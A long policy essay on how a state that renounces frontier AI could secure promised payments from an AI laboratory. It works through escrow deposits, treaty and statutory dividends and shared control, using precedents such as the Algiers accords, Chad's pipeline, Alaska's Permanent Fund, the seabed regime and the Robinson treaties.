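A stream of AI benefits would be much harder to secure through escrow. The hostage exchange took hours, Algeria could judge whether the condition was met by counting the hostages as they boarded an aircraft, and the United States was returning Iran's own money. A state promising AI benefits would have to leave its own assets in escrow for years, while someone judged whether each benefit had arrived.

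### The account that Iran stopped refilling

The accords also set up a longer-lasting deposit, this time to guard against default by Iran. Thousands of Americans and American companies had claims against Iran. The United States agreed to end their lawsuits in its courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six chose the other three. To make sure successful claimants were paid, Iran agreed to leave some of its unfrozen assets in a security account.

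In August 1981 the United States transferred a further $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch settlement bank, which placed $1 billion in the security account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran had to refill the account promptly whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it. A treaty in the Dutch Tractatenblad (1981) gave the banks involved immunity from jurisdiction for this work, which made it harder for anyone else to tie up the money in court.

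Iran refilled the account for many years. In November 1992, some large awards cut the balance to $253.6 million, and Iran stopped refilling it. In the case that led to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000), Iran argued that the account already held enough because only two private claims remained, for at most $62 million before interest. It also blamed low oil prices, its war with Iraq and hostile American acts. The United States included a counterclaim of its own and put the outstanding total above $500 million.

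The tribunal rejected Iran's arguments. It reasoned that the two governments could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as the tribunal worked through the claims, but they had chosen a fixed minimum. It added that no one could know how much the remaining claims were worth without deciding them. The tribunal nevertheless issued no order, because it expected Iran to comply.

Iran did not comply. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal "requested" that Iran refill the account and acknowledged that it had no power to enforce its decisions. It also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims in the meantime. Iran answered that it had paid every award against it and would add money if a future award required it.

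The account therefore worked as a way of paying claimants. Iran neglected the guarantee when the private claims were nearly finished and claimants had little left to lose. A state that gave up its frontier AI programme would still have much to lose at that stage, because it would expect its largest payments last.

The United States had asked the tribunal to let it pay any award it owed Iran into the security account until the balance was back at $500 million. The tribunal declined in 2000, although the two governments had agreed to do this with part of a settlement in 1996. Such a rule would suit an AI agreement, and negotiators could include it from the start. If the deposit fell below its minimum, the laboratory's customers in other countries would have to pay their bills to the custodian until the deposit was full again. This would refill the deposit even if the laboratory objected, provided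 that those countries enforced the rule.

The United States also pledged in the accords not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs, but no deposit backed that promise. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* describes a still-undecided case that Iran brought under this pledge in 1996 over sanctions and alleged covert operations. The United States argued that the pledge was a general political commitment and created no legal obligation. Iran still has no ruling on that question 45 years after the pledge, and in 2026 it reportedly filed another case over American military operations. The missing deposit explains only part of the difference in outcome between this promise and the secured ones, because non-intervention is much harder to define than a bank transfer.

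### Chad's oil account

In 2000 the World Bank agreed to help finance a $4.2 billion pipeline to carry oil from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon. Chad's government was poor and had little experience of managing such sums, so the Bank made its loan conditional on controls over the revenue, as Halifax Initiative's *Bank pulls out of disastrous Chad-Cameroon pipeline* explains. A Chadian law assigned 82% of the revenue to education, health, rural development and similar purposes. Oil money passed through an account in London on its way to Chad, and the government had to save part of it for future generations.

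The oil began to flow in 2003, and in December 2005 Chad's parliament changed the law. According to GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters*, campaigners complained that the government had scrapped the savings fund and added arms to the list of priorities. The World Bank responded in January 2006 by withholding new loans and suspending about $124 million in aid, as Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported. It also froze the London account, as Common Dreams (2008) recounts in an article hostile to the whole project.

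President Idriss Déby threatened to shut off the oil. The World Bank lifted its suspension in April, and in July Chad promised to spend 70% of all government revenue, not just oil money, on priority programmes to reduce poverty. It broke that promise too, according to a Bank statement reprinted in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008). In September 2008 Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million of its loan early, and the Bank withdrew. Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008) put Chad's expected oil revenue that year at about $1.4 billion, so the final repayment equalled about 17 days of oil revenue.

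The World Bank had the same problem as a state that closes its frontier programme early. It helped to build the pipeline first, then relied on Chad to keep its word. An analyst told TerraDaily that the Bank could do nothing once the pipeline was running. Oil & Gas Journal's *Chad's resource curse* quotes the Bank's own evaluators, who concluded that its programme in Chad had not achieved its main aim of reducing poverty and improving government.

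Better drafting could have avoided some of this. Chad's parliament wrote the rules for spending the money, so it could rewrite them. By contrast, any change to the Algiers escrow agreement required written consent from all four signatories: the United States, its Federal Reserve bank, Iran's central bank and Algeria's. The London account also held income on its way to the government, with no separate reserve for the people the money was supposed to help. The Bank could put pressure on Déby by freezing the account, but it could not use the money to build schools. A renouncing state needs a deposit that the custodian will pay to it after a default.

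### Keeping chips abroad

Patell and Guest suggest a kind of deposit that did not exist in 1981. The United States could install a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run its models. Because it could keep using the chips, the United States could tolerate leaving them there indefinitely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

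Patell and Guest designed this deposit to secure restraint from aggression. They do not discuss using escrow to secure a share of AI's benefits, which would require several changes to the arrangement.

To deter an attack, the host only has to be able to punish the attacker, so the ability to destroy the chips is enough. But destroying them would not provide a state with the medicines or money it is waiting for. To provide those benefits, the host would need to rent out the computing power and pass on the income, or hold cash as well as chips. The renouncing state might like to host the chips itself, but it could then seize them and restart its frontier programme, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

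The judge also has a harder job. An attack that threatens a country's survival is easy to recognise, but benefits can arrive late, only in part, or as an inferior model. Somebody has to measure the shortfall and release a matching part of the deposit.

On the other hand, the side providing the benefits has much less to gain by cheating than the aggressive government in Patell and Guest's model. That government holds back only if its deposit is worth at least as much to it as dominating its rivals, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what dominance is worth. A government that withholds benefits gains only what it saves by not delivering them.

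Chips have some advantages over gold or cash. They last only a few years, so the laboratory has to keep replacing them to keep using the site. If it stopped, the renouncing state would know early that the laboratory might be preparing to default. The parties could also require the laboratory to keep a fixed share of its chips abroad, perhaps 10%, so that the deposit would grow with the laboratory. But another government could seize these chips, so the laboratory would probably keep its best models at home and might come to value the foreign site less.

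### When to return the deposit

Patell and Guest name three difficulties with escrow: when to return the deposit, how large it must be, and how to stop a very powerful depositor from taking it back.

If the United States recovered its deposit on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore prefer assets, such as chips, that can stay in escrow indefinitely. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit long after American AI reached an agreed level of capability. Rivals would then have a period of relative safety in which to catch up or negotiate a new balance of power.

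The problem is easier when the promised benefits have an end date. A payer with one instalment left can save only that instalment by defaulting, so the custodian can return the deposit gradually as the remaining debt falls. For a dividend with no end date, the custodian would have to keep the deposit for as long as the dividend lasts.

### How large it must be

In the earlier worked example, the paying side owed 10 a year for ten years and stopped in the fourth year, when the renouncing state's threat to restart had faded. Suppose the paying side also puts down a deposit, which it loses if it ever stops paying and gets back after the tenth payment.

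At the start of the second year, the payer still owes 90. It would lose 22 by stopping, through the risk of a restart and the damage to its reputation, so the deposit must be worth at least 68 to keep it paying. The third year requires the same deposit, because the payer owes 80 and would lose 12 by stopping. Smaller deposits would be enough in the other years, for example 58 in the first and 63 in the fourth. A deposit of slightly more than 68 therefore makes all ten payments worthwhile, even for a far-sighted payer that would otherwise stop after one or two.

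That is more than two-thirds of everything the paying side has promised. Escrow on this scale is close to paying most of the bill in advance, and a government that refuses to pay early may well refuse escrow too. Escrow does protect the paying side better than early payment, because the custodian would return the deposit if the renouncing state reopened its programme.

The required deposit also grows with the promised payments. Suppose the laboratory pays $2 billion in the first year and 20% more each year after that, but the deposit stays at $10 billion, five times the first payment.

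| Year | Payment due | How long the deposit could replace missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.0 billion | 45 months |
| 6 | $5.0 billion | 22 months |
| 11 | $12.4 billion | 10 months |
| 16 | $30.8 billion | 4 months |

With level payments of $2 billion, the deposit would always cover 60 months. Interest would help a little. If the deposit earned 5% a year and the custodian reinvested the interest, it would cover about 15 months of payments in year 11 instead of 10.

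To keep the deposit at five times the current payment, the paying side would have to add to it every year. At 20% growth, each addition equals about 83% of that year's payment. In year 11 the paying side would owe the renouncing state $12.4 billion and the custodian $10.3 billion. It would be tempted to do what Iran did and skip the additions while still making the payments. Nobody would lose any income at first, so other governments might not object, but the deposit would shrink relative to the payments every year. The agreement should therefore treat a missed addition as a default, with the same penalties as a missed payment.

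Patell and Guest mention two other ways to stop AI-driven growth from making a deposit trivial. The deposit could increase automatically with the depositor's economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A government might hate to lose its national treasures even after becoming immensely rich. But a renouncing state that received them would have to sell them before it could pay for a hospital, and the original owner might threaten potential buyers.

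### Wealth that does not exist yet

Even a paying side that wanted to deposit enough might not be able to, because, as Forethought points out, escrow cannot hold wealth that its owner does not yet have. The laboratory in the table has revenue of $200 billion in year 1. If it pays 1% of its revenue, five times the payment due in year 16 is $154 billion, more than three-quarters of its year 1 revenue. If AI made the laboratory a hundred times richer, no deposit it could afford at signing would come close to covering the later payments.

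Forethought makes this point about private deals in which people bet on or insure against what AI will do to their wealth. They could sign contracts over future income instead, but courts in most common-law countries generally refuse to enforce the transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist. States usually have no court that could enforce such a promise between them, so the limit is at least as serious for them.

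A partial exception would arise if governments auctioned newly valuable resources, such as rights to the Sun's energy, as Forethought imagines. Somebody with twice as much money before the auction could buy twice as much, so money placed in escrow today would keep its share of the new wealth. A deposit of land, energy sites or shares in the laboratory might keep its value in a similar way. Shares would follow the laboratory's profits most closely, but its controllers could make them worthless by moving the business to another company, unless the renouncing state also shared custody of the laboratory.

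Escrow is therefore more useful for the first decade or so of an agreement, when the payments are small enough for the paying side to cover with assets it already owns. A renouncing state also loses most of its ability to restart during this period. Later, when the payments are larger, a deposit could give a government some months to adjust but could not replace the payments.

### Whether the custodian can be trusted

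The last difficulty Patell and Guest raise is that a government strong enough to overpower its rivals might also take its deposit back by force. They suggest the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as it saw an attack begin. The aggressor would then have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

Escrow would give a paying side that wanted to save money more reason to hesitate before defaulting. Without escrow, it could default by doing nothing, but to recover a deposit it would have to seize the money from a third country's central bank. That should deter a government that hoped to default quietly, though it would be a mistake to rely on it if the paying side no longer cared what other governments thought. Legal and financial pressure is probably a greater danger than military force. A powerful state could threaten to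 sanction the custodian, or to cut off its access to the laboratory's models, unless it handed over the money.

The custodian's government may also decide to keep the assets. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. About €210 billion of this was in the European Union, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. From 2024 the EU used profits from the assets to help Ukraine, but left the assets in Russia's name.

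EU governments originally had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 they made it open-ended. That month they also failed to agree on a plan to finance a large loan to Ukraine with the reserves, partly because Belgium feared that it might one day have to repay Russia. They decided to borrow €90 billion jointly instead. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow. At the start of 2026 the reserves still legally belonged to Russia, but Russia could not use them, and their return depended on a political decision by the governments of the countries where they were held.

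The freeze shows that a custodian's government can impose a condition the depositor never accepted, although the freeze was a response to an invasion and the reserves were not held in escrow. Such a government might do the same to an AI deposit if the paying side or the renouncing state became involved in an unrelated war. The deposit would then protect nobody, even if every payment dispute had a clear answer.

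Iran's central bank had a similar experience in New York, where American authorities froze about $1.75 billion in bonds and interest in a Citibank account. Iran took the matter to the International Court of Justice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US* reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over that part of the case, because the 1955 treaty Iran relied on did not protect central banks. An escrow agreement should therefore name the institutions that hold the deposit and give them explicit immunity, as the Dutch treaty did for the security account.

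The choice of custodian at Algiers was also clever. The Bank of England held the assets in Britain, an American ally, but took its instructions from Algeria, which Iran had accepted as mediator. Neither side had to trust a custodian that favoured the other. Such a pair would be harder to find for an AI agreement if the United States and China jointly controlled the laboratory, because few countries could resist pressure from both.

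Dividing the deposit among several countries would reduce the risk of losing all of it. If a custodian has a 5% chance each year of freezing or surrendering the assets it holds, the chance that it does so within ten years is about 40%. Splitting the deposit equally among custodians in four countries leaves the expected loss the same but cuts the chance of losing everything to under 3%. This assumes that the four decide independently, but they might all comply if the paying side threatened them all at once.

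The renouncing state could also ask to hold part of the deposit in its own central bank. No foreign government could then freeze that part, but the paying side would probably treat it as already spent and offer less elsewhere in the deal.

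## Fixing dividends in treaties and national law

A deposit in escrow can cover missed payments for a few months, but a state that gives up its frontier AI programme expects income for decades. Negotiators often propose a dividend, a regular payment tied by rule to the laboratory's revenue or a fund's returns, so that nobody has to decide each year whether to pay. Governments can stop following such a rule without repealing it, as Alaska's government has done since 2016.

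### From the treaty to the bank account

Suppose State A in the sample clause owes $1.2 billion. The money will arrive without a new political decision only if four conditions are met. A treaty must oblige State A to pay. A national law must order one of State A's officials to make the payment. That official must have standing authority to draw the money from the treasury. If the official refuses, the renouncing state must have access to a court that will hear its case and that State A's government obeys.

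Most promises between states are backed only by a treaty, not by national law. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not use its national law to justify breaking a treaty, so the lack of a national law is no excuse either. If State A's parliament refuses to provide the money, State A is in breach, but the renouncing state can only protest, retaliate or go to a tribunal that both sides have accepted.

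### Why a later American law can override a treaty

If State A is the United States, its constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes part of "the supreme Law of the Land". In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of Dominican sugar argued that a treaty entitled them to the duty-free treatment that Hawaiian sugar received. The Supreme Court held that treaties and statutes have equal rank, so when they conflict, American courts apply the later one.

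A year later the court applied the rule to Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had left California with an official certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was at sea. The judges accepted that the new law broke treaties with China but still refused to let him land. Congress could override a dividend treaty in the same way. If it passed a law in 2040 forbidding payments to the renouncing state, American judges would enforce it.

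Congress can also stop a payment by doing nothing. Under the constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation law, which both houses must pass. The president and two-thirds of the Senate can ratify a treaty without the House of Representatives, so the House may first vote on the bargain when it is asked to fund it. In 1796 it approved the money for the Jay Treaty with Britain by only 51 votes to 48. In 1867 the United States agreed to buy Alaska from Russia for $7.2 million and took possession that October. The House did not approve the money until July 1868, almost three months after it was due. Russia had already handed over the territory, much as a state that gave up frontier AI would already have closed its programme.

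A foreign government would struggle to sue the United States for the money. A federal statute bars the court that hears most large money claims against the United States from considering claims based on treaties with other countries, unless Congress has allowed them. Congress could allow such claims in the law that carries out the AI agreement. If the renouncing state then won, the Treasury could pay from the Judgment Fund, an appropriation that needs no yearly vote.

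Three Pacific states have arrangements fairly close to a dividend fixed in treaty and national law. Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands let the United States keep other countries' militaries out of their territory and waters, and receive grants and services in return. Palau and the United States agreed on a new round of payments in 2010, but Congress didn't approve it until 2017 or fully fund it until 2018, making smaller stopgap payments in the meantime. In 2024 Congress made the payments more secure by approving $7.1 billion for the three states over 20 years as mandatory spending. A later Congress could still repeal that law, but it has a reason not to, because the islands could let Chinese forces in.

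Contracts bind the US government somewhat more tightly than treaties do. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not cancel a promise in the government's bonds to repay in gold of a fixed value. But it awarded Perry, the bondholder, nothing because he had not proved a loss. A renouncing state could ask for the dividend to be made a contractual debt as well as a treaty duty. The debt would be harder to cancel, and a default might alarm the government's other creditors.

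### Alaska's formula

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may not spend the principal. From 1982 each resident received an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings under a formula set by statute. The state added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21% of the total and paid out half of that. If the fund earned $2.5 billion a year for five years, residents shared about $1.3 billion.

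Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and Alaska's government ran short of money. The legislature's budget for 2016 included an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, in line with the formula. Governor Bill Walker cut this amount to $695.65 million with a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out or reduce single entries in a budget. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the legislature did not vote to override the veto, and each eligible resident received $1,022, about half of what the legislature's figure implied.

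Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, sued with two former legislators. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, so that each legislature can decide how to spend it. But the 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should flow automatically, without needing the governor's approval, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017). The judges disagreed, concluding that the use of the fund's income is "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", as quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

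Alaska's dividend statute used the word "shall", set a payment schedule and included a formula that let the state calculate the amount to the cent. But the statute did not authorise the state to spend the money without a yearly appropriation, and after 2017 only a constitutional amendment could have changed that. The legislature left the formula in law and began choosing a dividend each year alongside the budgets for schools and roads. In 2025 it chose $1,000, when the formula would have produced well over $3,000.

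Alaska's governor cut the dividend even though its recipients could vote in the next election. A foreign recipient would have no vote, so its dividend would be easier to cut in a bad year. Alaskans have still received a dividend every year since 1982, probably mainly because they can vote. Alaska's constitution has also kept the fund's principal intact. An AI agreement could protect the dividend better by placing the fund's assets in a separate body that the recipient owns, so that the income never enters the paying side's budget.

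### The seabed's promised revenue

In the 1970s mining companies expected to gather metal-rich nodules from the deep Pacific floor. Few countries had the necessary technology, and the others wanted a share. In the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), governments declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining there.

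The 1982 terms were unusually definite. A company would owe at least $1 million a year. Once production began, it could pay either 5% of the metals' market value, rising to 12% after ten years, or a smaller charge plus 35% to 70% of the net proceeds from mining. It would also have to offer its technology on fair commercial terms to a mining company owned by the Authority, if that company could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.

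The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. By 1993 enough states had joined to bring the convention into force the following year, but almost all were developing countries that could not mine the deep seabed, so the 12% payments might never have produced any money. In July 1994 governments adopted a second agreement, which prevails wherever the two texts conflict. It removed the compulsory technology sales, the $1 million fee and the percentages. It required only that payments be fair and comparable to those for mining on land, and left the rates to later negotiation. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States, which signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved either text.

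Governments rewrote the promise to share seabed mining revenue before anyone had mined commercially, and by late 2025 the International Seabed Authority had still not agreed on the payments that miners would owe. This is a problem for Forethought's argument that states should agree on shares before anyone knows who will win, because the seabed parties did agree early and their agreement did not last. But the uncertainty in 1982 was limited, since everyone knew which countries had the technology, and those countries had never accepted the terms.

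The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. Congress added a tax of 0.75% of the metals' value, with the revenue to go into a trust fund for sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990, before anyone had mined any metals subject to it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, including for international waters, and to study whether international benefit-sharing was feasible. Days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had explored the Pacific under contracts from the Authority, applied to Washington instead.

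Other companies followed. Schuler (2026) reported in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had cleared an early regulatory step in June. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, later certified The Metals Company's exploration application. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the two groups. The Metals Company expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

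James (2026) objects in *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* that American licences let companies bypass the UN's protections. Many governments also argue that the common-heritage principle binds states outside the convention. The United States rejects that view and accepts no duty to pay the Authority. A state considering an AI dividend should therefore ask whether the country most likely to control the laboratory has ratified the promise. The countries hoping for seabed revenue, like the recipients of climate finance, at least had not given up a programme in exchange.

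### Canada's four-dollar annuity

In the 1840s the government of the Province of Canada began licensing mines on the northern shores of Lakes Huron and Superior. The land belonged to the Anishinaabe, who demanded a treaty. In September 1850 their chiefs signed two with William Robinson, who acted for the Crown. Under each treaty they gave up a vast territory for £2,000 at once and a perpetual annuity. The annuity was £600 a year for the Huron communities and £500 for the Superior ones, or about $1.70 and $1.60 a person.

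The Crown could not afford a larger annuity, so Robinson added a clause to let it rise with the land's revenue. Under the Huron version, reproduced in Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaty Texts* (1964), the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time" if the territory ever produces enough for the government to increase it "without incurring loss". However, nobody would receive more than £1 a year (then about $4) "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

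Robinson had considered giving the Anishinaabe an account of future land sales instead. He decided against it because, as he explained in a report that Morris reprinted in *The Robinson Treaties*, it would cause the government much trouble and let troublemakers raise suspicions about the figures. Nobody therefore had a duty to publish what the land earned.

The Crown raised the annuity to $4 a person in 1875 and never raised it again. In the 1890s Canada and Ontario went to court over which of them had to pay it. From 1927 to 1951 Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for Indigenous claims without the government's permission. The Superior communities sued in 2001 and the Huron communities in 2014.

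Both governments had admitted the breach by the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the court unanimously called the $4 payment a "mockery" of the promise. The law blog ABlawg (2024) highlights the court's remark that the Crown had lost the moral authority "to simply say 'trust us'". But the court held that the clause did not promise any particular sum. The Crown had to raise the annuity up to $4 when revenue allowed. Beyond that "soft cap", it had to decide honourably whether to pay more and how much, and courts could review its decision.

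The Huron communities had already settled for 10 billion Canadian dollars, half from Canada and half from Ontario. The Superior communities had asked for about $126 billion in damages at trial. The court gave the Crown six months to reach a settlement with them or set the amount itself. Canada and Ontario together offered $3 billion, the communities asked for $35.7 billion, and in January 2025 the two governments set the compensation at $3.6 billion. Wilfred King, a chief who took part in the talks, complains in APTN News' *Robinson Superior Treaty Settlement was doomed to fail, suggests Gull Bay chief* that nothing had compelled the governments to listen.

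In February 2026 a judge upheld the $3.6 billion. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) records widely differing estimates of what the Crown had earned from the Superior territory since 1850, after costs and with interest.

| Estimate | Net revenue, billions of Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Ontario at trial | −4.2 |
| Ontario in its 2025 decision | 2.7 |
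| Canada in its 2025 decision | 11.2 |
| Superior communities at trial | 56.9 |

All these estimates came from the same historical accounts. Ontario calculated a loss partly by deducting the cost of replanting forests in years when nobody was replanting them in the territory. It also deducted part of the cost of roads and railways built to settle the province. Canada accepted the communities' figures but applied 5.3% interest instead of their 7.2%. A million dollars withheld in 1900 grows to about $640 million by 2025 at the lower rate and to $5.9 billion at the higher one.

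The two governments then reached the same total, $3.6 billion, through different calculations. Ontario awarded all of its $2.7 billion and added $900 million for tax revenue and generosity. Canada awarded 27% of its $11.2 billion, about $3 billion, then added $600 million. The judge called the match an "unexplained coincidence" and criticised Ontario's reasoning, but found Canada's good enough to justify the amount.

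Even then, some of the money did not reach its recipients. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, one of the 12 Superior communities, told its members in *Frequently Asked Questions* that six communities had received their shares, but that its own 7.38% was on hold until it settled a separate land claim. The annuity itself had still not risen by September 2025. In Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), officials advised their minister to say, if asked about the $4, that the government was working on a process to update it.

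The Anishinaabe had some advantages that a renouncing state would lack. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, and the Canadian government obeys Canadian courts. Even so, 23 years passed between the first lawsuit and a final ruling on what the treaty clause meant. The sample clause avoids some of these disputes because it sets a percentage of gross revenue, appoints an auditor from the first year and fixes the interest rate in advance.

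### Why a fixed sum shrinks

Other Canadian treaties promised a fixed annuity with no clause for raising it. Under Treaty 8, signed in 1899, members of the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation still receive $5 a year. They are suing for an increase, arguing that their ancestors expected the payment to keep its value (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). If prices had risen by only 2% a year since 1899, $5 would now buy what 40 cents bought then.

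Rapid growth would shrink a fixed AI dividend's share of world output much faster. If governments promise $100 billion a year when the world economy produces $100 trillion, the dividend is 0.1% of output. If the economy then grows by 20% a year for ten years, it produces about $619 trillion, and the same payment is about 0.016% of output. Keeping the original share would take about $619 billion a year.

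Linking the sum to consumer prices, as many contracts do, would preserve its purchasing power, but its share of world income would shrink as the world grew richer. The sum might even fall in dollar terms, because AI could make many goods cheaper. If prices dropped by 5% a year, an indexed $100 billion would be about $60 billion after ten years. That would buy the same goods as before, but a state that hoped to keep up with its neighbours would have fallen far behind.

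A fixed sum needs no accountant to calculate it, and it protects the recipient if the laboratory earns little. It works best as a minimum beneath a share that grows, as in the sample clause.

### Revenue or shares

A renouncing state could receive a percentage of the laboratory's revenue, or own part of the laboratory and receive a share of its profits. If the laboratory took in $600 billion a year and spent $450 billion, its profit would be $150 billion. A right to 1% of revenue would then bring in $6 billion a year, as would a 4% shareholding if the laboratory distributed all its profit. Later decisions by the laboratory's controllers could affect the two payments differently.

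| What happens | 1% of revenue, $ billion | 4% of shares, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory distributes all its profit | 6 | 6 |
| It reinvests all its profit | 6 | 0 for now |
| It overpays its controllers' other companies by $100 billion | 6 | 2 |
| It doubles the number of shares and gives the new ones to its controllers | 6 | 3 |
| Its controllers move five-sixths of the business to another company they own | 1 | 1 |
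| Revenue triples while costs only double | 18 | 36 |

Shares gain value if automation makes the laboratory more profitable, but they also depend on more of the decisions its controllers make. If the laboratory sold new shares at a fair price, the renouncing state would own a smaller percentage of a richer company and lose nothing. It would lose if the laboratory issued shares cheaply to insiders, and a 4% holding would be too small to outvote the controllers. A right to buy new shares in proportion to its holding helps only a state with the cash to use it, so a poorer state should ask for free shares that keep its holding at 4%.

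A revenue share is easier to check, but the amount paid depends on where the income is recorded. The states that control the laboratory could order it to supply AI almost free to companies in their own countries and then tax those companies' gains, which would reduce the revenue to be shared. Something similar happened to the Anishinaabe in Ontario, though not through a deliberate plan. Direct revenue from mining, forests, land and water fell from 30% of the province's income in 1913 to less than 1% in 2020, partly because governments had begun to tax companies' and workers' incomes instead. The sample clause counts discounted services to State A and State B at full price. It should do the same for discounted services to their companies, and it should include income that moves to any business the two states control.

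Iran had several of these problems with one company. In 1901 the country, then called Persia, granted oil rights to the investor William Knox D'Arcy for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16% of yearly net profits. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company took over the rights, and in 1914 the British government bought a majority of the company. Britain also secured cheap fuel for its navy, which reduced the profits that Persia shared. The company and Persia argued for years about whether the 16% applied to the profits of subsidiaries abroad.

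In 1933 Iran and the oil company replaced the profit share with a payment for each ton of oil plus 20% of the dividends above a set amount. The payment per ton was hard to manipulate, but after the Second World War the British government pressed companies to hold dividends down to control inflation. Iran's income lagged behind the company's profits, and Britain collected more from the company in tax than Iran did in royalties.

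An AI agreement could copy the payment per ton by charging for each unit of computing power the laboratory uses, which inspectors might already be measuring for safety reasons. The laboratory would find it difficult to avoid this charge by moving revenue between companies. But a fixed charge would miss most of the gains if each unit became more valuable, so the renouncing state would want it only as a second minimum beneath a revenue share. The renouncing state would also lack the remedy Iran used in 1951, when it nationalised the oil wells on its own territory.

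## Sharing control of the laboratory and automating enforcement

Iran could seize the oil company's wells in 1951 because they stood on Iranian soil. A state that gives up its frontier AI programme could gain similar leverage over the international laboratory if the laboratory needed that state's consent to run.

Such a power would do well in the payment test. Suppose the laboratory earns $600 billion a year and owes a renouncing state $6 billion. If that state could halt the laboratory, each idle day would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue, so a four-day stoppage would cost more than the whole year's payment. This would still be true if revenue and the payment both grew tenfold. The harm from stopping payment, *H*, would therefore grow with the laboratory, whereas the threat to restart a closed programme weakens.

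### Votes and ownership

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan for sharing control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production.

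The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the goals it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

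A typical renouncing state would get money from this plan but very little power. Forethought reserves 10% of the equity for countries that stop training frontier models, half divided equally and half by population. A country with 1% of the world's people would own about 0.08% of the project, but a board seat requires a stake of more than 1%. Forethought also doesn't include paying what the project owes among its examples of major decisions, so a renouncing state would need to have it added.

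Members' voting shares might not last either. Forethought's draft treaty is interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Members could therefore be renegotiating their shares just after the largest shift in power. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States began with about 61% of the votes and accepted a 40% ceiling in the permanent agreement of 1973. But the United States' partners controlled the ground stations and telephone networks that made the satellites useful, and an AI laboratory might need its partners less.

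Ownership is worth little if another government controls the site. In the 1970s Iran lent France more than $1 billion and took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, whose plant in southern France enriched uranium. The stake entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution Iran stopped its payments, and when it later asked for uranium, France refused. In a 1991 settlement, France agreed to repay the loan with interest, but Iran never got the uranium.

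Urenco, a rival that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up at about the same time, has lasted much better. The three governments decide the main questions unanimously, and Urenco built plants in all three countries, so no host could seize everything. The three countries were also allies with their own enrichment expertise. Hausenloy and colleagues would put their single AI laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore. This would avoid giving a superpower the site but leave everyone dependent on one host.

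Having staff in the laboratory gives a state more information than power. Its engineers might notice a hidden training run or a delayed medicine, but the host could expel them immediately.

### Keys and refusals

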